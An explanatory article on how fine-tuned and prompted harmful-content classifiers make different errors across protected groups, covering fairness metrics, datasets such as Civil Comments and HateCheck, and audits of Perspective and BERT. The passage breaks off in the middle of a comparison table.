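# Fine-Tuned and Base Models for Detecting Harmful Content: How Errors Change Across Protected Groups

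## How harmful-content classifiers work and how their errors are counted by group

A harmful-content classifier is a program that decides whether to flag a piece of text. Online platforms use them because users post far more than human moderators can read. Definitions of harm differ between classifiers. Some detect hate speech, which *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines roughly as abuse aimed at people because they belong to a protected group. Others detect toxicity, a wider and vaguer notion. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make someone leave a conversation. A protected category is a characteristic such as religion, race, gender or disability, and a protected group is the people who share one form of it,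 such as Muslims.

Developers can build a classifier from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, by using the model as it is with a prompt that describes the task, or by training it further on comments that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Further training usually reduces the total number of mistakes, but not evenly. A model can make fewer mistakes overall while flagging more harmless comments about one religion or race.

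### From language model to detector

A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The scores depend on the model's millions or billions of weights. To compute them, each layer of the network turns the text into a list of numbers called activations. Developers first train the weights only to predict text, which produces a pretrained checkpoint, and often then train the model to follow instructions. For detection purposes, a base model is one that developers have not fine-tuned to detect harmful content, even if they have trained it to follow instructions.

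The cheapest detector is a base model with a prompt. Zero-shot classification gives the model an instruction and no labelled examples. Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 S. They put each comment inside a fixed wrapper that asks for "Yes" if the comment is toxic and "No" otherwise. They then took the model's scores for those two tokens, $s_{\text{Yes}}$ and $s_{\text{No}}$, and turned them into a probability with the softmax function:

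$$p=\frac{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{s_{\text{No}}}}$$

The detector flags the comment when $p$ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. The model's weights don't change, so its earlier training and the wording of the prompt determine what it treats as toxic.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found that models with 7 billion weights can strongly and unpredictably favour particular answer tokens. Reordering the options or replacing the words with emojis did not solve the problem. Their models were predicting the gender of reviewers rather than detecting harmful content, but the scoring method was the same comparison of two tokens. Constantly favouring "Yes" has the same effect as lowering the threshold. More harmless comments are flagged, and most of the increase falls on groups whose harmless comments already score close to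 the threshold.

Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled comments to the prompt and still leaves the model's weights unchanged. Studies disagree on whether the examples help. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), they raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Roman Urdu hate speech from 72% to 91%, and *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) also reports a substantial gain. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), however, reports that none of the few-shot prompts it tried matched its zero-shot prompt. Prompted results therefore apply to one model with one prompt and should not be read as a fixed property of the model.

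A linear probe brings in training but leaves the language model alone. The developer runs each labelled comment through the frozen model, collects the activations $h$, and fits a simple classifier to them:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and only $w$ and $b$ change during training. Atwood and colleagues fitted such a probe to the final layer of PaLM 2 S. They call it their "fine-tuned" classifier, which can be confusing because the weights of PaLM 2 S did not change.

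Probes work because models often contain the relevant information even without being trained for detection. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small classifiers on the frozen activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores (a measure defined below) of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks of harmful content. How far probes fall short of fine-tuning depends on the data. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that a probe on the text-embedding model NV-Embed scored about 2 points of F1 lower than a fine-tuned NV-Embed on one dataset. On two others, the probe scored lower than a different fine-tuned model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold tuned on one dataset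 did not transfer to another.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, usually along with a classification head, a small extra output layer that converts the last activations into "harmful" or "harmless". Unlike a probe, full fine-tuning can change how the model represents a comment, but it takes a lot of computing power for large models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, inside the layers. According to *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, this can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3. Researchers often use both methods. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses full fine-tuning for small models and adapters for large ones, up to 27 billion weights, so comparing a small fine-tuned model with a large one can also mean comparing two training methods.

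To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a study must compare the same model, given the same prompt, before and after training. *From Specialization to Generalization* makes this comparison. On the dataset AMI18, a model with 4 billion weights scored 59.8 from the prompt alone and 81.0 after training with that prompt. It scored 78.4 when the researchers left AMI18 out of the training data, so most of the gain came from training on related datasets.

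### What the training minimises

Probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning normally all minimise the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss. For $n$ comments, with $y_i=1$ if comment $i$ carries the label "harmful" and $y_i=0$ otherwise, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Confident mistakes cost the most. A harmless comment with $p=0.9$ adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with $p=0.1$ adds about 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, but the average can be split by group. If every comment belongs to exactly one group, and group $g$ has $n_g$ comments with average loss $L_g$, then

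$$L=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g$$

A group with 1% of the comments gets 1% of the weight. If a change to the model lowers the average loss on the other 99% by 0.01, it reduces $L$ even if it raises the small group's average loss by any amount less than 0.99.

This arithmetic is only a partial explanation, because a big enough network can fit every training example, leaving no training errors to trade between groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It was at least 99.9% accurate for every group on the training photographs. On new photographs, its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 41.1%. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The network had fitted those few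 examples without learning a rule that worked for other blond men.

Developers seldom train language models to that point. They usually stop after a few passes through the data, when the trade-off still applies. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training the language model BERT early on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy on the training data was 78.6% for the worst group, compared with 91.5% on average. A hate-speech classifier can have both problems, because comments about a small group have little influence on the weights and give the model few examples to generalise from.

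### Type of harm, target group, author's group

Results "by category" can mean three different things, and papers do not always make clear which.

One way to group a classifier's errors is by type of harm, such as threats, insults, slurs or comparisons of people with vermin. Error rates split this way can show that a classifier catches open threats but misses insinuation. They don't measure who is harmed by the mistakes.

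Errors can also be counted by target group, meaning the group that a text is about or attacks. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, stress that a text has a target group whether or not it is toxic. One of their examples, a comment that women and non-white people face disadvantages in hiring, is about several racial groups but attacks none of them. An analyst needs harmless texts like this to measure false alarms by group. Because one comment can concern several groups, the groups overlap and their counts do not add up to the total.

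Errors can also be counted by the author's group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Earlier work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, as summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English or came from self-identified African Americans. Researchers seldom know who wrote a tweet, so they often infer the author's group. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a statistical model that estimates the probability of each of four dialects from the words of the tweet.

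A tweet about dinner written in African American English has an author group but no target group. If a classifier wrongly flags it, error rates by target group will not include the mistake. Atwood and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and the *WILDS* (2020) version of Civil Comments all count errors by target group. *WILDS* is a collection of benchmarks for models that face data unlike their training data.

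### Counting the errors

For any one group, a comparison of the classifier's decisions with the labels gives four counts, which together form the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Two rates describe the mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses:

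$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad\text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

A classifier's error profile lists its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) for each group. A high FPR means that legitimate comments about the group are removed, often including comments by its own members. A high FNR means that abuse of the group stays up.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

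$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=1-\text{FNR}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful texts are in the sample, whereas FPR and FNR do not. Two groups can therefore have the same error rates but different F1 scores if harmful texts are more common in one group's sample. F1 also excludes true negatives.

To compare groups, Atwood and colleagues divide a group's false positive rate by that of a reference group, which in their tests on religion is Christians:

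$$\text{FPR ratio}=\frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{group}}}{\text{FPR}_{\text{reference}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment of harmless comments. Their choice of measure goes back to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $A$ for the group, equality of opportunity requires

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)$$

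where $Y=1$ stands for the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who will repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. Moderation has no obvious counterpart. Atwood and colleagues treat a harmless comment that stays up as the good outcome, so for them equality of opportunity means equal false positive rates. Borkan and colleagues keep $Y=1$ for toxic comments, and for them the same phrase means equal recall. A classifier can pass one version and fail the other.

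Equalised odds requires both at once, equal recall and equal false positive rates. Ding and colleagues measure how far a classifier falls short by taking the larger of the two gaps:

$$\text{EOD}=\max\big(\,|\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B|,\;|\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B|\,\big)$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. Demographic parity is a cruder standard. It compares how often the classifier flags each group's comments and ignores whether the flags are right. A perfect classifier would fail it wherever one group attracts more real abuse than another.

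Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group fares worst, and its value depends on what counts as a group. The designers of the *WILDS* benchmark split comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. The measure then becomes

$$\min_g\;\min\big(1-\text{FPR}_g,\;1-\text{FNR}_g\big)$$

They count errors separately for harmful and harmless content because two groups can have the same accuracy even when one group's errors are false alarms and the other's are missed abuse. Ding and colleagues report accuracy by target group without separating the two kinds of error.

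All of these measures except the loss depend on a threshold. Lowering it catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. Borkan and colleagues avoid the threshold by using measures based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. They compute it in three ways for each group. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data, and a low value means false positives are more likely for the group. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments from the rest of the data, and a low value means false negatives are more likely.

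### A worked example

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 comments, 900 are about group A (800 harmless, 100 hateful) and 100 are about group B (70 harmless, 30 hateful). The imbalance between the groups is realistic.

| | Base model, A | Base model, B | Fine-tuned, A | Fine-tuned, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 80 (10%) | 14 (20%) | 32 (4%) | 21 (30%) |
| Hateful comments missed | 30 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 20 (20%) | 3 (10%) |
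| All errors | 110 | 23 | 52 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 87.8% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 76.0% |
| F1 | 56.0% | 64.6% | 75.5% | 69.2% |

Fine-tuning cuts the errors from 133 to 76 and raises overall accuracy from 86.7% to 92.4%. But the classifier now flags 30% of harmless comments about B, up from 20%. The ratio of B's false positive rate to A's rises from 2 to 7.5, and the equalised odds difference rises from 10 to 26 percentage points.

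Several common summary metrics would not show this. Accuracy on B falls by only one point, because the extra hate caught nearly offsets the extra false alarms. F1 on B rises. Worst-group accuracy, in the *WILDS* sense, is 70% both before and after, although the worst group changes from hateful comments, whether about A or B, to harmless comments about B.

Ratios can mislead in the other direction, by rising even when error rates fall for both groups. Suppose fine-tuning had lowered the FPR from 10% to 4% for A and from 20% to 12% for B. The gap between the groups would have narrowed from 10 points to 8, but the FPR ratio would have risen from 2 to 3. A ratio alone cannot show whether a group's error rate rose or just fell by a smaller proportion than the other group's, so the rates must be reported with it.

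Small samples also make these rates imprecise. With 70 harmless comments, a rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rise from 20% to 30% in the example is a difference of seven comments.

### How three test sets came about

Borkan and colleagues built Civil Comments from 1.8 million comments on online forums. Crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". For 450,000 comments, workers also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities the comment refers to, using a list that did not include age. Workers catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Of all the comments, 8% are toxic, compared with 14% of those that refer to women and 28% of those that refer to gay people. A model trained on such data can lower its loss by treating mentions of gay people as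 a sign of toxicity.

The dataset stores each label as a share of raters, so every research team has to choose a cut-off. *WILDS*, which has at least ten raters per comment, counts a comment as toxic if a majority of them said so. Atwood and colleagues count a comment as toxic if any rater said so. Their false positives therefore include only comments that no rater found toxic, a stricter standard for "harmless" than the majority rule, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable.

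Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, wanted a scale in place of a yes or no. Their Measuring Hate Speech dataset has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter and 11,143 annotators in the United States. They deliberately oversampled comments that looked either hateful or supportive towards some identity group, so the raw share of hate in the data is no guide to its share on the platforms. Annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. A statistical model from educational testing, the Rasch model, then combined the answers:

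$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that annotator $j$ gives comment $n$ the grade $k$ rather than $k-1$ on question $i$. The comment's hate score is $\theta_n$. The other terms account for the difficulty of the question ($\delta_i$), the annotator's severity ($\alpha_j$) and the difficulty of reaching that grade ($\tau_k$). Two annotators can thus disagree about a comment without either being wrong, if one is stricter.

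The scale is meant to run from support for genocide at the top to solidarity with a group at the bottom. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, which describes a public release of 39,565 comments, puts hate speech at roughly 0.5 and above, and counter-speech or support below −1. Ding and colleagues split the scale at 0.5, so neutral and ambiguous comments count as harmless. The labels cover eight kinds of target, including age and disability, with 42 subgroups. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that the data also include the annotators' demographics, so that researchers can check whether members of a group judge comments about it differently.

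HateCheck consists of constructed test cases rather than real posts. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and wrote 29 functional tests, each for one specific ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" (compared with "I hate immigrants") or a denunciation that quotes the hate it condemns. Most cases come from templates with a slot for the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed 173 cases from templates on which the annotators had disagreed too much, leaving 3,728.

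Since each group appears in the same sentences, a difference in error rates between groups must come from the group's name rather than from what people write about it. Real comments never allow such a clean comparison. However, the test cases are less realistic, since they average nine words and more than two thirds are hateful. There are also few cases per group. The test of neutral statements has 126 cases, or 18 for each group, so a single mistake changes a group's false positive rate by almost six points.

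## Early trained toxicity classifiers and comments that mention identity

By September 2017 the New York Times and the Guardian were moderating reader comments with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. It gave high scores to some harmless sentences that mentioned identity. *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Slides that the conference organiser Data Council put online also list a score of 0.82 out of 1 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was opening, and 0.46 for a one-line definition of the word "Muslim".

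The problem came from the training set, which had too few harmless comments containing words for race, religion or gender. The labels were sound. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy when users found the problem. A second audit showed that most training comments containing these words really were toxic.

### Counting identity words in Wikipedia comments

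In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the fault in a classifier whose training data they could inspect. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a design older than today's language models, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall.

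| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
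| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that 9.6% of the training comments are toxic, as in the researchers' test set. For "gay":

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}=\frac{0.03\times0.096}{0.005}\approx0.58$$

These figures are rough, because the published frequencies are rounded and some words are very rare ("transgender" appeared in only about 26 comments). Even so, they don't quite match Google's account, since only the figure for "gay" is above one half, and the figure for "black" is barely above the average for all comments. Either Perspective's own training data were more lopsided than the Wikipedia comments, or Google worded its account loosely.

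### From co-occurrence to a high score

A very small classifier is enough to show how these counts turn into false alarms. Let $x_i=1$ if comment $i$ contains the word "gay" and $x_i=0$ otherwise, and let the score be $p_i=\sigma(b+w x_i)$. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the word's weight $w$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

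Only comments that contain the word contribute to this sum. Training keeps raising $w$ until the sum reaches zero, when the average score of those comments equals the share of them that are toxic. With the Wikipedia figures, every comment with the word "gay" would score 0.58 and every other comment about 0.09. The weight $w$ would be about 2.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag all comments with the word.

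A real classifier also uses the other words in the comment. If most toxic comments that contain "gay" also contain insults, the insults get most of the weight and $w$ shrinks. It stays above zero as long as some abusive comments contain "gay" but no other sign of toxicity that the model can recognise. This remaining weight hardly affects the score of a long comment, but it can determine the score of "I am a gay man", which has few other words. Short sentences also tend to get higher toxicity scores, because toxic comments tend to be shorter and the network was sensitive to length.

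The network could in principle have used context to separate harmless uses of identity terms from abusive ones. Dixon and colleagues argue that it did not learn to because the training data had so few harmless examples that treating the terms themselves as signs of toxicity produced hardly any errors for training to correct.

The counts don't explain every case. "Bisexual" and "heterosexual" were rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, so the small classifier above would give them negative weights. Yet when Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, harmless sentences with "bisexual" received higher toxicity scores than harmless sentences about other identities about 85% of the time, and those with "heterosexual" did so 87% of the time. Perspective's training data may have differed from the Wikipedia set. Another likely reason is that neural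 networks represent words with similar uses by similar numbers, so learning to associate "gay" with toxicity also raises the scores of similar words to some extent.

### Adding harmless sentences

If the shortcut comes from missing examples, adding them should weaken it. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages containing the most affected terms from Wikipedia articles and added them to the training set as non-toxic. They checked 1,000 of the passages instead of having people label them all, and 99.5% of those were harmless. For each term and each range of comment lengths, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share down to the average for the whole dataset. By a rough calculation from the published frequencies, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 harmless additions.

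They compared three versions of the classifier, each trained ten times: the original, one with the targeted passages added to its training data, and a control with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles added instead. The control matters because any extra harmless text might have helped. For the test, they wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with identity terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

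On ordinary comments the targeted additions cost almost nothing. The AUC was 0.960 for the original and 0.959 with the targeted passages. On the template sentences it rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while the control fell to 0.946. To measure unevenness, the researchers added up how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t}\,\lvert \text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\rvert$$

This sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose to 77.7 in the control. A sum over some 50 terms can't exceed 50, so the published totals presumably pool the ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from just under 15 percentage points to about 10.5. The same sum for false negative rates fell from 36.7 to 30.7, so the rate of missed abuse also became more even across terms.

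The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism because the only change was a few thousand harmless passages, and randomly chosen ones didn't help. The fix still left more than two thirds of the unevenness. The test also favoured the fix, because its short template sentences used the same kind of identity words that the researchers had rebalanced.

### Which error, and for which groups

Jigsaw used this method on Perspective itself. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text. To see which kind of error each group suffered, they used the three AUC measures from the previous section. In the formulas below, $s$ is the score, $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ are the toxic and harmless comments that mention group $g$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are those in the rest of the data:

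$$\text{Subgroup AUC}=P\big(s(D_g^+)>s(D_g^-)\big)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC}=P\big(s(D^+)>s(D_g^-)\big)\qquad \text{BNSP AUC}=P\big(s(D_g^+)>s(D^-)\big)$$

A low subgroup AUC means that the model separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group, so no threshold works well for that group. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives.

On template sentences, the terms with the clearest problems were these:

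| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BNSP AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| straight | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another identity more often than not. The subgroup AUC of 0.98 shows that the model still separated hostile from friendly sentences when both contained the word. The word raised the scores of both kinds. A higher threshold for those sentences alone would have fixed most of the errors, which a single threshold for all sentences could not do. Some abusive sentences containing "straight" scored too low, a mild version of the opposite problem.

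By version 6, most of the ranking errors were gone, but the classifier still raised the scores of harmless sentences containing "gay". These sentences outscored harmless sentences about other identities 97% of the time, compared with 98% before, though they outscored actual abuse less often.

Borkan and colleagues found that performance was lower and differed more between groups on real forum comments from Civil Comments than on the templates. Scores skewed towards toxicity most for comments about black people, gay people and Jews, and least for comments about men, Christians and Asians. For short comments about gay people, version 1's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. This failure was worse than the one on the templates because a separate threshold for the group could not have corrected it.

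The correction helped mostly where Jigsaw had added data. Version 6 did better on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the added text. It didn't improve for black people or Asians, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

### One architecture, two training sets

Röttger and colleagues also used HateCheck, the set of constructed test sentences described earlier, to test a pretrained language model, BERT. They fine-tuned it separately on two collections of labelled tweets, one of 24,783 published by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017 and one of 99,996 published by Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues in 2018. Only 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets, respectively, were hateful, so the researchers gave the hateful ones extra weight in the loss, which also makes a model more likely to flag text as hateful.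 On held-out tweets from their own collections, the two classifiers performed almost equally, with macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful tweets) of 70.8 and 70.3.

The researchers also tested two commercial systems, Two Hat's SiftNinja and Perspective. For Perspective, they used a 50% cut-off on the "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than the general toxicity score. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on sentences that are identical except for the group named.

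| Target group | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

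Changing the training tweets lowered accuracy for disabled people from 71.0% to 37.1% and raised it for women from 34.9% to 52.3%. Accuracy for gay people hardly changed. A developer could not have detected this pattern from the two overall scores.

Roughly three quarters of these sentences are hateful, so the low figure for women in the first column must come mostly from missed abuse. The labels may explain this. Davidson's collection has a separate class for tweets that are offensive but not hateful, which the researchers merged into "non-hateful". If most sexist insults were in that class, the model learned to treat them as non-hateful. Its results on slurs that people use about themselves fit this explanation. It correctly labelled all 15 sentences with a reclaimed sexist slur as non-hateful, but wrongly flagged every sentence with a reclaimed homophobic slur.

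SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful sentences, so its similar scores across groups are not evidence of fairness. A classifier that never flagged anything would also get about the same accuracy for every group.

The harmless sentences show the identity shortcut more directly. These figures are again percentages of correct decisions.

| Harmless sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
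|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

BERT trained on Davidson's tweets flagged four out of five neutral statements such as "I live with two [identity]". Perspective, tested in December 2020, classified most of those statements correctly but did much worse on statements objecting to hate. Part of the reason may be that Jigsaw had added neutral prose from Wikipedia articles to the training data, and such prose contains few sentences objecting to hate.

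Perspective's even accuracy across groups also depended on the test. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) re-examined the HateCheck templates using raw scores. For each of 333 templates, it measured how far the scores of the seven versions, one per group, were from their median. Perspective scored sentences higher when they named gay people, black people or Muslims, and lower when they named women or disabled people. On more varied sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Perspective caught 97% of the hate against black people but 62% of the hate against women and 55% of the hate against disabled people. The shortcut therefore leads a classifier to raise false alarms about groups whose names are associated with abuse in the training data, and to miss abuse of other groups.

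These experiments compare the effects of different training sets, and their results agree. None of them compares a model before and after fine-tuning. BERT is pretrained to fill in missing words, and the classification head that researchers attach to it starts with random weights. Until the model is fine-tuned, its output doesn't usefully indicate whether a comment is hateful, so there is no earlier error profile to compare. Dixon's network likewise existed only as a trained classifier.

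Later work with a newer model is consistent with this. In Casula and Tonelli's *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, the language model DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,000 posts, did worst on HateCheck's sentences about trans people, with an F1 of 0.10 for the hateful class. Adding some 30,000 copies of those posts with words swapped, inserted or deleted raised F1 for every group, but by different amounts. Trans people moved from last to fourth of the seven groups, at 0.49, and women fell from fourth to last, at 0.40. The standard deviation between runs was 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the group, so the exact order is uncertain.

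### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It attributes the shutdown to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has become more capable.

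*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 papers that use or study it. The paper also points out that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that users could pin, which is a problem for all published results on the service, including those above. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The HateCheck figures from December 2020 therefore describe a model that users may not have been able to query a year later.

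Outsiders also can't check why Perspective made the errors it did. Dixon's team demonstrated the identity shortcut on public Wikipedia data, but the only explanation of the commercial model's errors comes from Google, and Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. Meanwhile, they have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow comparisons on those texts but not tests on new ones.

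Perspective will continue to influence other models after the service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Google and DeepMind have also reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Because Perspective flagged harmless writing by and about gay people too often, this filtering removes too much of that writing. An older classifier's errors can therefore affect a language model before anyone prompts or fine-tunes it to detect hate.

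## General-purpose and purpose-built models compared group by group

The two main alternatives to classifiers like Perspective are now general-purpose models that developers prompt, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, and newer purpose-built moderation models, which are often language models fine-tuned to flag harmful text. Audits find large differences in error rates between groups for both kinds of model. Fine-tuning is only one of several possible causes, so comparing the two kinds does not by itself show how fine-tuning changes each group's error rates.

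### Seven systems on the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on the same sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large are general-purpose models and worked from a prompt. Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral are purpose-built. The general-purpose models all date from 2024, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

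Each hateful sentence combines "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are criminals" or "are a plague on society". Most sentences then add a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appears in the same 7,668 combinations, which makes 958,500 hateful sentences. About 319,000 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones test for false alarms. As with HateCheck, a difference in results between groups can come only from the group's name.

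The general-purpose models labeled each sentence "flag" or "safe" and graded it from 1 to 10. Fasching and Lelkes had first tested ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers barely changed between prompts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 for every model. Prompt wording therefore explains little of the disagreement between systems, at least on sentences as blunt as these.

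The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

| System | Kind | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
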